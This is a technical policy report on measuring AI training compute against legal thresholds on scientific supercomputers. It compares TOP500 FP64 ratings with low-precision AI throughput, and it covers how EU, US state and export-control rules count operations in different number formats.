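# Counting AI training compute on scientific supercomputers

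## Compute limits and the machines they would apply to

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial-intelligence model. Lawmakers in the European Union and several US states use this total to decide which models fall under their strictest rules, and some advocates of an international agreement on AI have proposed caps on it. The most common limits are 10^25 and 10^26 operations. Scientific supercomputers are ranked worldwide by how many operations per second they sustain while solving a large system of equations, and that speed does not directly show how quickly a machine could bring a model to a legal limit.

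Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue for using training compute in regulation because a developer can estimate it before training starts, an outside party such as a cloud provider can check it without learning proprietary details, and models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable. They concede that compute is a crude proxy for risk, since some models with high totals may do little harm and better algorithms steadily reduce the compute that a given capability requires. They therefore recommend it as a first filter, with tests of the model itself determining which safeguards follow. A prohibition requires a more accurate count than a filter does, because an error of a third could determine whether a training run is lawful, rather than only whether a regulator examines the model.

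### Operations, speeds and number formats

A floating-point operation (FLOP) is a single addition, multiplication or similar step on floating-point numbers. Floating-point form is the computer's version of scientific notation, in which each number has a sign, some significant digits and an exponent. This report uses FLOP for a quantity of operations and FLOP/s for a speed, measured in floating-point operations per second. Press reports often write "FLOPs" for both.

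Heim and Koessler illustrate the difference with Nvidia's A100, a chip common in AI data centres. Its peak speed is 312 trillion FLOP/s in a 16-bit format, so a week at that speed comes to 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. At constant peak speed, reaching 10^25 FLOP would take about 53,000 of these chips for a week, or a thousand for roughly a year.

A speed also means little without its number format, which sets how many bits the computer uses for each number. FP64 uses 64 bits and carries about 16 significant decimal digits. Simulations of weather or nuclear weapons often need that precision because rounding errors can build up over millions of steps. FP32 carries about seven digits. BF16 covers nearly the same range of magnitudes as FP32 in half the space but keeps only two or three digits. Neural networks train well on it because training tolerates a good deal of noise. FP8 halves the space again. INT8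 has no exponent and stores one of 256 whole numbers. Shorter numbers need less memory and smaller circuits, so a chip can process more of them each second. Nvidia rates the A100 at up to 19.5 trillion FLOP/s in FP64, a sixteenth of its 16-bit speed.

### What a training run computes

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, arranged in layers. Training adjusts them using text, which software first splits into tokens, pieces about the size of a short word. In the forward pass, the chips send a batch of tokens through the layers, multiplying by the parameters and summing the results to predict each next token. A formula then measures the error in the predictions. In the backward pass, the chips go through the layers in reverse and calculate how a slight change to each parameter would affect the error. The update adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction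 that reduces the error, and the cycle starts again with the next batch. A large run repeats this cycle hundreds of thousands of times.

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. The backward pass takes about four, because it computes how the error depends on both the parameters and the intermediate values passed between layers. The update adds a few operations per parameter for each batch, but the usual estimate ignores them because a batch can contain millions of tokens.

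### Two ways to estimate the total

When Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024, no standard method for measuring training compute existed. An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) now describes two. The first starts from the model:

C ≈ 6 · P · D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is the sum of the two forward and four backward operations. For one model in the annex, with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. D includes every pass over the data, so another model in the annex, which went through the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, has a D of about 10 trillion. A model trained on 36 trillion tokens, as two of the small models in the annex were, would cross 10^25 FLOP at about 46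 billion parameters and 10^26 at about 460 billion.

The approximation suits dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. For a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters on each token, P has to be the number used per token. The formula also omits the operations that compare each token with the others in its context, the stretch of text the model handles at once. A footnote in the annex treats these as negligible if the parameter count is well above a twelfth of the context length, a test that practically every language model passes. The scaling-law paper by Kaplan and colleagues, which the annex cites, instead compares the context length with the width of the model's layers, which is far smaller than the parameter count. By that measure, the real total for a model with layers 8,192 numbers wide would be double 6·P·D at a context of about 98,000 tokens.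 Training on long documents can therefore push the real total well above 6·P·D.

The second method starts from the hardware:

C = N · L · H · U

N is the number of chips, and L is how long they run, in seconds. H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s, as stated by its maker for a given number format. U is utilization, the average share of that peak achieved during the run. If the chips differ, H is an average weighted by the number of each type. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer calculates each period separately and adds the results. The annex applies the formula to a language model that took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, the successor to the A100. With a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s and an assumed utilization of 50%, the total is about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. On the same assumptions, 10^25 FLOP takes 5.6 million chip-hours, or a little over three weeks on 10,000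 H100s, and 10^26 FLOP takes nearly eight months on the same chips.

The European Commission lets developers choose either method, provided that they believe the result is accurate to within 30% and document their assumptions. A developer knows P and D from the design of the run. The operator of a shared machine may know neither, but does know how many chips a job occupied and for how long. The hardware formula is therefore the natural starting point for a supercomputer. The next sections cover the peak speed H and the number formats it depends on, then the utilization U, then the time L that a machine with N chips needs to reach a limit. Later sections cover which runs belong in one total, what happens when several sites share the work, and which records can support the figures.

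### The limits in December 2026

Under Article 51(2) of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk unless its provider successfully contests the classification. The provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These rules have applied since August 2025, and the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) puts the start of enforcement at 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The EU amended the Act in 2026, mainly to postpone other duties. The proposal for that amendment did not change the threshold, which the technology lobby group CCIA called "outdated" (Euronews, 2025). The Commission's guidelines also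 treat training compute above 10^23 FLOP as one sign that a model is general-purpose.

In the United States, the figure of 10^26 goes back to Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required developers to report training runs above it. The order also set a separate reporting threshold for computing clusters, at 10^20 operations per second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but states have adopted its threshold for models. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Operations in integer formats such as INT8 therefore count, and the total includes later fine-tuning as well as the original run. The definition covers a developer as soon as it begins a run that it intends to take past the limit, so it has to forecast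 the total as well as measure it. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. From January 2027, a state agency must advise every year on whether to change the definitions, and must consider how easily outsiders can verify them.

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition, including the reference to integer operations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, as does an Illinois law, SB 315, which also uses 10^26, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois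 Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Congress has enacted no threshold. On 30 November 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticised a 10^25 cutoff under discussion for federal law. He argued that it would burden smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

Proposals for an international agreement go beyond reporting and safety duties. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight of them in *How to Catch a GPU* and found numerical limits in four: those of Al Ramiah and colleagues, Scher and colleagues, Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*. Most of the four set both a cap that nobody may exceed and a lower level above which the activity needs a licence or is monitored. The table lists them alongside the laws.

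| Rule or proposal | Total operations | Speed | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51(2) | Above 10^25: presumption of systemic risk | None | In force, enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU guidelines | Above 10^23: one sign of a general-purpose model | None | Guidance |
| California SB 53 | Above 10^26: definition of a frontier model | None | In force since January 2026 |
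| New York RAISE Act | Above 10^26: same definition | None | Signed; takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Above 10^26: definition of a frontier model | None | Signed; takes effect January 2027 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Cap 10^25 | None | Proposal |
| Scher and colleagues | Cap 10^24, or 10^23 for post-training; monitoring from 10^22 | Monitoring from 16 H100 chips | Proposal |
| Miotti and colleagues | Cap 10^27; licence from 10^25 | Cap 10^19 FLOP/s; licence from 10^17 | Proposal |
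| Aguirre | Cap 10^27; licence from 10^25 | Cap 10^20 FLOP/s; licence from 10^18 | Proposal |

The strict caps differ by a factor of a thousand, and the lowest is below the level at which EU law merely presumes a risk. The proposal by Scher and colleagues sets a separate cap on post-training, the further training that a developer gives a finished base model. The proposal would cover machines as small as two ordinary eight-chip servers, whose sixteen H100s have a combined peak of about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s.

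Speed limits restrict a facility whatever it is computing. Aguirre wants caps on the operation of AI as well as on its training, so that systems can become neither too powerful nor too fast. Speed limits also determine how soon a facility can reach a cap on total compute. At 10^19 FLOP/s, the speed cap proposed by Miotti and colleagues, a facility would need 10^8 seconds, a little over three years, to reach their total cap of 10^27 FLOP. The speed cap is therefore the main restriction on a run at one site under their proposal. Under Aguirre's, which allows 10^20 FLOP/s, a developer could reach the total cap of 10^27 FLOP at one site in 116 days.

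### Exascale machines

An exascale machine is a supercomputer that sustains at least 10^18 FLOP/s in FP64 on High Performance Linpack (HPL), the equation-solving benchmark behind the TOP500 list. The five on the list include three at US Department of Energy laboratories (El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore, Frontier at Oak Ridge and Aurora at Argonne) and JUPITER at Forschungszentrum Jülich, a research centre in Germany. Limits written for commercial AI clusters fit these machines poorly. A company that trains a frontier model typically devotes a large cluster to it for weeks or months, and the revenue test in the state laws is written for such a company. A research centre divides its machine among many projects and allots time in node-hours, where a node is a computer within the machine that holds several accelerators (GPUs or similar chips). The scientists who train a model there usually don't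 run the machine, and its total output over a year may include climate simulations, materials science and dozens of small models, none of them near a threshold. Speed limits create the opposite problem, because they can apply to a machine even if nobody has ever trained a model on it. An exascale machine's HPL result alone reaches the level at which Aguirre would require a licence and is ten times the level set by Miotti and colleagues.

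## From a TOP500 rating to AI throughput

The hardware formula, C = N · L · H · U, requires a chip's peak speed in the number format that the training run uses. Operators of scientific supercomputers usually publish the whole machine's FP64 speed on the HPL benchmark instead. No fixed multiplier converts one to the other, because the ratio depends on the machine's chips. Across the five exascale machines, the 16-bit peak ranges from 5 to about 50 times the HPL result.

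### How HPL produces a speed

HPL times a machine while it solves a dense system of linear equations, Ax = b. A is a table, or matrix, of n × n known numbers, b is a list of n known numbers, and x holds the n unknowns. "Dense" means that almost none of the entries in A are zero. TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark* requires every entrant to use LU factorization with partial pivoting, a systematic form of the elimination method that schools teach for two or three equations.

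The program subtracts multiples of the first row from all the rows below it to eliminate the first unknown from them. It then uses the second row to eliminate the second unknown from the remaining rows, and continues until the last row contains only one unknown. Before each step, it finds the largest number in the current column and swaps that row to the top. These swaps, called partial pivoting, keep rounding errors from growing. The process leaves two triangular matrices, L and U, from which the program can work out the unknowns one after another.

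At step k, the program updates a block of (n − k) × (n − k) numbers, with one multiplication and one subtraction for each. That makes 2(n − k)² operations, and the sum over all n steps is close to

(2/3) · n³

Solving for the unknowns afterwards adds about 2n² operations, which is negligible when n is in the millions. HPL calculates a system's speed by dividing a fixed total for a given n by the running time, rather than by counting the operations the chips execute. The rules ban Strassen's method because it multiplies matrices in fewer operations, so the fixed total would overstate the work done.

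The current record belongs to LineShine, a machine at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen that became the fifth exascale system in June 2026. Its run lasted 16,181 seconds, about four and a half hours, at 2.198 × 10^18 FLOP/s. The credited total is therefore about 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly half of what it took to train the small language model in the European Commission's annex. Setting this total equal to (2/3)n³ gives an n of about 37.6 million, and a matrix of that size takes up 11.3 million gigabytes in FP64. *CerebroSim* (2026), a paper on brain simulation with LineShine, lists 22,680 nodes with 576 gigabytes of memory each, or 13.1 million gigabytes in total, so the matrix filled almost nine-tenths of the machine's memory. Entrants may choose n freely, and they choose a large one because the arithmetic grows with the cube of n while the data grows only with its square, so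 the chips spend a smaller share of their time waiting for data.

### Measured and theoretical speed

The TOP500 list gives two FP64 speeds for each machine. Rmax is the best speed the entrant measured on HPL, and it determines the rank. Rpeak is a theoretical speed, calculated by assuming that every arithmetic unit is busy in every clock cycle.

LineShine's Rpeak can be calculated from its processor specifications and core count. The machine has no GPUs and runs entirely on a Chinese processor, the LX2. Each LX2 has 304 cores, or independent processing units, and each core can perform 128 FP64 operations per clock cycle at 1.55 billion cycles per second. Multiplying these three numbers gives 60.3 trillion FLOP/s per processor, the same peak that Dongarra (2026) reports. The TOP500 list gives LineShine's total as 13,789,440 cores, which makes 45,360 processors, or two for each of the nodes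 that *CerebroSim* describes. Their combined peak is 2.736 exaflop/s, where one exaflop/s is 10^18 FLOP/s.

The table shows the speeds of the top five machines on the June 2026 list (TOP500, 2026) and of Alps, a Swiss machine below exascale on which researchers have trained large language models. In November 2026, TOP500 (2026) announced that its top ten had not changed since June.

| Rank | Machine | Rmax (exaflop/s) | Rpeak (exaflop/s) | Rmax as a share of Rpeak |
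|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | LineShine, China | 2.198 | 2.736 | 80% |
| 2 | El Capitan, United States | 1.809 | 2.821 | 64% |
| 3 | Frontier, United States | 1.353 | 2.056 | 66% |
| 4 | Aurora, United States | 1.012 | 1.980 | 51% |
| 5 | JUPITER Booster, Germany | 1.000 | 1.226 | 82% |
| 10 | Alps, Switzerland | 0.435 | 0.575 | 76% |

El Capitan has a higher theoretical peak speed (Rpeak) than LineShine but ranks below it, because LineShine's measured speed is a larger share of its peak. These shares also depend on how TOP500 calculates Rpeak. TOP500 uses the advertised clock rate and warns that processors may run at a different one, which would change their real efficiency.

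### What the rating leaves out

A good HPL result shows that a machine can multiply large matrices in FP64 for a few hours while it does nothing else. Many scientific programs make other demands on a machine. The High-Performance Conjugate Gradient (HPCG) benchmark solves a system of equations whose matrix is mostly zeros. The chips use each number only once or twice after fetching it from memory, so memory speed limits performance. According to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026), LineShine leads this ranking too, with 22.00 petaflop/s, 1% of its HPL speed. El Capitan and Frontier also reach about 1% of their HPL speeds, and Aurora reaches about half a percent. Japan's Fugaku, ninth on HPL, comes third on HPCG because it reaches 3.6%.

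For AI, by contrast, HPL understates a machine's speed. Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying dense matrices, as HPL does, so HPCG results are far too low to be a good guide. But training does not need FP64, and HPL results do not reflect the faster circuits that most recent chips have for lower-precision numbers.

The list also covers only machines that someone enters, and owners have no duty to take part. TOP500 (2026) invites submissions twice a year, verifies a random sample and rejects machines built mainly to score well on the benchmark. LineShine took first place the first time it appeared on the list. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) counts 18 Chinese systems on the November list against 163 American ones, a gap that reflects willingness to submit as well as capacity. Microsoft's Eagle, a cloud system with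 Nvidia H100 chips, is the only machine in the top ten from a large AI or cloud company. A regulator who used the list to find machines able to train large models would miss most of them.

### Why shorter numbers run faster

A vector unit, the older kind of parallel arithmetic circuit, multiplies two rows of numbers pair by pair, so two rows of eight numbers yield eight products. A matrix unit multiplies every number in the first row by every number in the second, which yields 64 products, and adds each one to a running total in a square grid. Each number the chip fetches is therefore used in eight multiplications instead of one. *High-Order Spectral Element Methods for Wave Propagation on ARM Multicore CPU* (2026) describes a matrix unit in every core of the LX2 and puts its peak at about four times that of the ordinary vector instructions.

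A row also holds more numbers when each one is shorter, and the multiplier circuits shrink faster than the numbers do. A multiplier's area grows roughly with the square of the number of significant bits, which is 53 for FP64 and 8 for BF16, so dozens of BF16 multipliers can fit in the space of one FP64 multiplier. The running totals need more precision than the inputs because they accumulate thousands of small products. Hardware therefore usually multiplies BF16 numbers and adds the results in FP32, as the course slide *Precision vs. Flop/s Performance* shows. The "16-bit" in "16-bit peak" refers to the inputs to the multiplication, while the additions are done at 32 bits.

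How much faster a chip runs in 16-bit arithmetic than in FP64 depends on what its designers built it for. The LX2's speed doubles each time the numbers halve in length, so its ratio of 16-bit to FP64 speed is 4. Dongarra lists 60.3 trillion FLOP/s in FP64, 120.6 trillion in FP32 and 241.2 trillion in FP16, a 16-bit format similar to BF16. AMD's MI250X, the accelerator in Frontier, has a ratio of 8 according to its datasheet, and the newer MI300A in El Capitan has a ratio of 16. Both AMD chips can also run FP64 in their matrix units at twice the ordinary FP64 rate, which would halve these ratios. Nvidia's H100 has a ratio of about 15, using its matrix units for both formats.

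### Peak throughput of whole machines

To find the 16-bit peak of a machine, one multiplies the number of chips by the peak of each. Frontier has 37,888 accelerators, and AMD gives the MI250X a peak of 383 trillion FLOP/s in FP16 and BF16:

37,888 × 383 × 10^12 FLOP/s ≈ 1.45 × 10^19 FLOP/s

Sources differ on both inputs. In *Climbing the Summit and Pushing the Frontier of Mixed Precision Benchmarks*, Lu, Matheson and colleagues, who worked on Frontier shortly after its launch, put it at 9,408 nodes with four accelerators each. The total of 37,632 accelerators is less than 1% below the figure used here. Their 16-bit peak differs more, at 1,192 trillion FLOP/s per node, or 298 trillion per accelerator. That would reduce the machine's total to 1.12 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Frontier has since exceeded that speed in a measured run of HPL-MxP, the mixed-precision benchmark, so AMD's figure is the better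 ceiling. It is also the kind of figure requested in the European Commission's annex.

The next table shows the same multiplication for all six machines, using chip counts from their operators and peaks from the makers' datasheets. The FP64 column is Rpeak from the TOP500 list. The 8-bit column shows FP8 where the chip supports it and INT8 where it doesn't.

| Machine | Chips | 16-bit peak per chip (trillion FLOP/s) | FP64, whole machine (exaflop/s) | 16-bit, whole machine (exaflop/s) | 8-bit, whole machine (10^18 operations/s) |
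|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 45,360 LX2 | 241 | 2.74 | 10.9 | 43.5 (INT8) |
| El Capitan | 44,544 AMD MI300A | 981 | 2.82 | 43.7 | 87.4 (FP8) |
| Frontier | 37,888 AMD MI250X | 383 | 2.06 | 14.5 | 14.5 (INT8) |
| Aurora | 63,744 Intel Max 1550 | 839 | 1.98 | 53.5 | 107 (INT8) |
| JUPITER Booster | 23,536 Nvidia GH200 | 989 | 1.23 | 23.3 | 46.6 (FP8) |
| Alps | 10,752 Nvidia GH200 | 989 | 0.57 | 10.6 | 21.3 (FP8) |

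These figures exclude sparsity. Chipmakers often advertise a second peak, twice as high, for matrices in which half the entries are zero in a fixed pattern, because the chip can skip the zeros. Training normally uses full matrices, so using the higher peak overstates H by a factor of two.

The order of the machines changes between columns. LineShine, first on the TOP500 list, has five times the HPL speed of Alps, which is tenth, but their 16-bit peaks are nearly equal. JUPITER has less than half of LineShine's HPL speed but twice its 16-bit peak.

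Aurora's place at the top of the 16-bit column is less certain. Its Rpeak is 31 trillion FLOP/s per accelerator, even including the CPUs' contribution, while Intel lists 52 trillion. Rpeak apparently assumes a clock rate about 40% below the chip's maximum. If the 16-bit units also run at the lower rate, Aurora's real 16-bit peak is closer to 30 exaflop/s than 53, which would put it behind El Capitan. The choice of peak doesn't affect a compute estimate if the utilization U was calculated from the same peak, because the errors in H and U then cancel. The estimate can be wrong if it combines a datasheet peak with a utilization figure from a different machine.

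The 8-bit column needs the most caution. Frontier's chips run INT8 no faster than 16-bit arithmetic, while the LX2 runs INT8 four times as fast as 16-bit. Developers rarely train models in INT8, so LineShine's 43.5 × 10^18 INT8 operations per second do not make it equal to JUPITER for training, which reaches a similar figure in FP8.

### A benchmark for mixed precision

HPL-MxP, formerly HPL-AI, measures how fast a machine runs when most of the arithmetic is low-precision. *HPL-MxP Benchmark* (Dongarra and Luszczek, 2025) describes a faster procedure that must reach the same final accuracy as HPL.

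The program sets up a matrix that needs no row swaps. It factorizes this matrix into L and U in low precision, with at least 16 bits, to get a rough solution. It then switches to FP64, calculates the difference between Ax and b, and uses the existing L and U to find a correction. After a few corrections, the answer is normally as accurate as one from HPL. The run is invalid if it takes more than 50 rounds or if the final answer fails HPL's accuracy test.

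On Frontier, Lu and colleagues used three number formats in one run. Their program handled the narrow strips at the edge of each block in FP32. It processed the large remaining block, which accounted for nearly all the arithmetic, by multiplying FP16 numbers and adding the products in FP32. It made the corrections at the end in FP64 on the CPUs.

HPL-MxP counts the same number of operations as HPL, about (2/3)n³, and divides it by the total time. That time includes the corrections, but the operations in them aren't counted. Dongarra and Luszczek stress that the results are "not the traditional flop/s", because the number format changes between stages. An HPL-MxP score is best understood as the speed an ordinary FP64 solver would have needed to finish the same problem in the same time.

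The rules have also changed. An older version, HPL-AI's *Rules*, set no minimum precision, so an entrant with fast FP8 circuits could nearly double its score on the same problem. The older rules also called for a matrix in which each diagonal entry equals the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. Dongarra and Luszczek now advise against matrices with such large diagonals for official runs, because the solution can be predicted without much of the work the benchmark is meant to test.

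In the June 2026 TOP500 results, El Capitan leads with 16.7 exaflop/s, 9.2 times its HPL speed. Aurora follows with 11.6 (11.5 times) and Frontier with 11.4 (8.4 times). LineShine is fourth at 7.92 exaflop/s, only 3.6 times its HPL speed. TOP500 attributes the small gain to its CPU-based design, which lacks dedicated low-precision accelerators. The LX2 chip does have matrix units, but they speed up FP64 as well as 16-bit work, so LineShine's gain is small partly because its FP64 speed is already high. The chip's theoretical 16-bit speed is four times its FP64 speed, so a gain of 3.6 is close to the most it allows.

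HPL-MxP is a better guide to AI work than HPL, but it does not measure training speed. Entrants pick the matrix size that suits their machine, whereas a model's design fixes the shapes of its matrices, many of them small. Training also includes steps other than matrix multiplication, and after every batch the accelerators must combine their results across the network before continuing. Even in HPL-MxP, Lu and colleagues found that faster arithmetic left communication as the main bottleneck. A benchmark run finishes within hours, while a large training run lasts for weeks, during which chips fail and the program has to stop and restart.

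The scores depend on software as much as hardware. Frontier's 11.4 exaflop/s is 79% of its 16-bit peak and LineShine's 7.92 is 72%, but El Capitan reaches only 38%. Lu and colleagues measured 2.387 exaflop/s on about 40% of Frontier. That would be 6 exaflop/s on the full machine if speed grew in proportion, and Frontier now achieves almost twice that. AI training can also exceed the score, because a developer who trains in FP8 can use circuits that the 16-bit minimum excludes.

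### Three runs on Aurora

Three finalists for the 2025 Gordon Bell Prize, the main annual award for supercomputing applications, used nearly all of Aurora. *Precision vs. Flop/s Performance* compares their results. Zhang and colleagues used only FP64 to calculate how electrons behave in materials, and sustained 0.71 exaflop/s on 9,600 nodes. Razakh and colleagues used a mixture of FP64, FP32 and BF16 to simulate how light interacts with quantum materials, and reached 1.87 exaflop/s on 10,000 nodes. Hatanpää and colleagues at Argonne ran AERIS, a neural network that forecasts the weather, in FP32 and BF16, and sustained 10.2 exaflop/s on 10,080 nodes.

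Per node, the three speeds are 74, 187 and 1,012 trillion FLOP/s. The AI program ran almost 14 times as fast as the FP64 program on the same hardware. The comparison does not isolate the effect of precision, because the programs perform different calculations, some of which suit the matrix units better than others. Still, an operator who converted an AI project's node-hours into operations at the speed of a typical FP64 simulation could underestimate the total by more than a factor of ten.

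The middle result also shows why a program that uses BF16 for some operations may still run at close to FP64 speed. If 90% of a program's operations ran at the AERIS rate and 10% at the FP64 rate, the slower 10% would take more than half of the running time, and the average would fall to about 450 trillion FLOP/s per node. A job description that lists BF16 among its formats is no basis for an estimate unless it also states how much of the work used BF16.

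Both of Aurora's benchmark results are fair guides to the speed of similar programs. The FP64 calculation reached 70% of the machine's HPL speed, and AERIS reached 88% of its HPL-MxP speed. But AERIS used only about a fifth of the 16-bit peak in Intel's datasheet, or a third of the lower peak suggested by Rpeak.

### Newer chips with less FP64

On older accelerators, a high FP64 speed at least implied a high AI speed. The reverse no longer holds, because chipmakers have begun to give up FP64 circuits to make room for short formats. *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (2026) compares recent Nvidia chips:

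| Chip | FP64 in matrix units (trillion FLOP/s) | FP8 speed as a multiple of built-in FP64 speed |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 67 | 30 |
| B200 | 40 | 113 |
| B300 | about 1.2 | 3,800 |
| Rubin R200 | none listed; emulated | 530 |

The B200 is slower in FP64 than the H100, which reaches 67 trillion FLOP/s with its matrix units. Dongarra and Luszczek also note this drop between the two generations. *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (2025) seems to contradict it, reporting 44.8 trillion FLOP/s in FP64 on the B200, a 1.32-fold increase over a comparison value of 34.0 trillion. But 34 trillion is the speed that Nvidia states for the H100 without its matrix units. INT8 rates are also lower on the B300 and Rubin than on the H100 generation, according to *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)*, so an 8-bit peak for these chips means little unless it specifies FP8 or INT8.

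Scientists can recover some of the lost precision through emulation, which builds FP64 results from many low-precision calculations. The best-known method is the Ozaki scheme. *DGEMM without FP64 Arithmetic* (2025) explains that it computes a high-precision matrix product from several low-precision ones, and variants exist for FP16, INT8 and FP8. The original version cuts each FP64 number into short slices, multiplies the slices separately and adds up the products. A later version, Ozaki II, divides the numbers by a dozen or more small integers, computes with the remainders and reconstructs the full result from them. Each emulated FP64 multiplication therefore takes many operations on the chip, and a legal count could differ by a large factor depending on whether it includes the FP64 multiplication or the operations used to emulate it.

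Researchers disagree on whether emulation is good enough for science. *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* argues that anyone predicting performance on the new chips should treat emulation as the normal way to multiply FP64 matrices. *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems* (2026) objects that most scientific programs do not spend their time on large matrix products. Ten of the eleven applications and benchmarks in that study were not dominated by FP64 matrix multiplication and depended mainly on the vector units, which the Ozaki scheme does not replace.

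On an H100, a program has to perform about 10 FP64 operations for each byte it fetches before arithmetic, rather than memory, limits its speed. On a B300 the figure is 0.16, so even programs that do very little arithmetic per byte have to wait for the FP64 circuits. On Rubin it rises back to 1.5. *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems* concludes that neither Nvidia's Vera Rubin nor AMD's MI455X can replace the accelerators in today's scientific machines for all uses. It recommends AMD's MI430X, which keeps substantial FP64 hardware alongside its AI circuits. If research centres follow this advice, the HPL ratings of their next machines will still be somewhat related to the machines' size, while the TOP500 becomes an even poorer guide to commercial AI clusters.

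Emulation cannot close the gap in the ratings under the present rules. TOP500's guidelines for the 2026 lists exclude "methods that emulate floating-point arithmetic in software using integer arithmetic", so that results remain comparable across machines. They also exclude solvers that work in lower precision and then refine the answer, as HPL-MxP does. The guidelines do not explicitly address emulation through FP8, which is a floating-point format, but their requirement that an entry perform about (2/3)n³ operations in double precision (FP64) would seem to rule it out as well.

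A cluster of 10,000 B300 chips would have an FP64 peak of about 0.012 exaflop/s from its built-in circuits, 1% of JUPITER's. A cluster would need more than 830,000 of these chips to qualify as exascale, even if HPL ran at full efficiency. In FP8, the same 10,000 chips would have a peak of about 46 exaflop/s, practically the same as JUPITER's.

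## How rules count operations of different precision

Chips run faster in shorter number formats, so a rule that limits the number of operations has to settle whether an 8-bit multiplication counts as much as a 64-bit one. EU guidance counts them equally, and the US state laws appear to do the same. US export controls on chips give more weight to operations on longer numbers.

### Equal counting and weighting by bit length

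Paragraph 125 of the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines states that "all operations should be counted equally, independently of floating-point precision". The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The annex on training compute does not mention integer formats such as INT8. Because the AI Act states its threshold in floating-point operations, a developer who trained partly in INT8 might argue that its INT8 operations do not count toward the threshold, although the words "all operations" suggest otherwise.

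The California and New York laws cover "integer or floating-point operations". SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, used the same wording, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The phrase assigns no weights, so the natural reading is that each operation counts once, whatever its format. Taken literally, it also covers the integer arithmetic that programs use to find memory addresses and count loop iterations. A developer can usually ignore this extra arithmetic, because matrix multiplication makes up nearly all the arithmetic in training.

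Export officials chose a different measure for chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines a chip's total processing performance (TPP) as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak number of multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total, so it counts as two operations. The bit length is that of the longer input to the multiplication, so a step that multiplies BF16 numbers and adds the result in FP32 has a bit length of 16. If a chip supports several formats, the highest score applies. Speeds that depend on skipping zeros do not count.

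One of the rule's main limits is a TPP of 4,800, which a chip reaches with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits. Nvidia's A100 is just above it, with 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits (312 × 16 = 4,992). The H100 scores about 15,800 in both BF16 and FP8, but only about 4,300 in FP64. LineShine's LX2 processor scores about 3,860 in FP64, FP32 and FP16, because its speed doubles each time the bit length halves. In INT8 it scores about 7,700, which is the figure that would apply under the rule.

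TPP was still in use in January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review of exports to China for chips with a TPP below 21,000, such as Nvidia's H200, if they also meet a limit on memory speed and other conditions. An independent US laboratory must confirm the chip's specifications, including its TPP, before export.

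TPP measures a chip's speed, but the same weighting could apply to a training total. If C is the number of operations in one format and b its bit length, the weighted total is

C × b / 16

A developer who used several formats would calculate this for each format and add the results. Dividing by 16 expresses the total in 16-bit operations, so the count for a model trained in BF16 stays the same.

### One total in three formats

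Suppose three developers each use 1.5 × 10^25 operations to train a model, one in FP64, one in BF16 and one in FP8. The last column of the table shows how long each training run would take on H100 chips running at peak speed.

| Format | EU guidelines | US state laws | Weighted by bit length | H100 chip-hours at peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^25 | 62 million |
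| BF16 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 4.2 million |
| FP8 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 7.5 × 10^24 | 2.1 million |

All three runs exceed the EU threshold of 10^25, and none reaches the state laws' threshold of 10^26. If the EU weighted operations by bit length, the FP8 run would fall below its threshold. The FP64 run would count four times as much as the BF16 run, although it needs about 15 times as many chip-hours. Bit length therefore tracks hardware use well between 8 and 16 bits on this chip, but poorly for FP64.

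### The case for equal counting

Counting all operations equally is simple because the formula 6 · P · D does not depend on number format. A weighted rule would also require developers to record which format the chips used for each part of the work, and an outside party to check those records.

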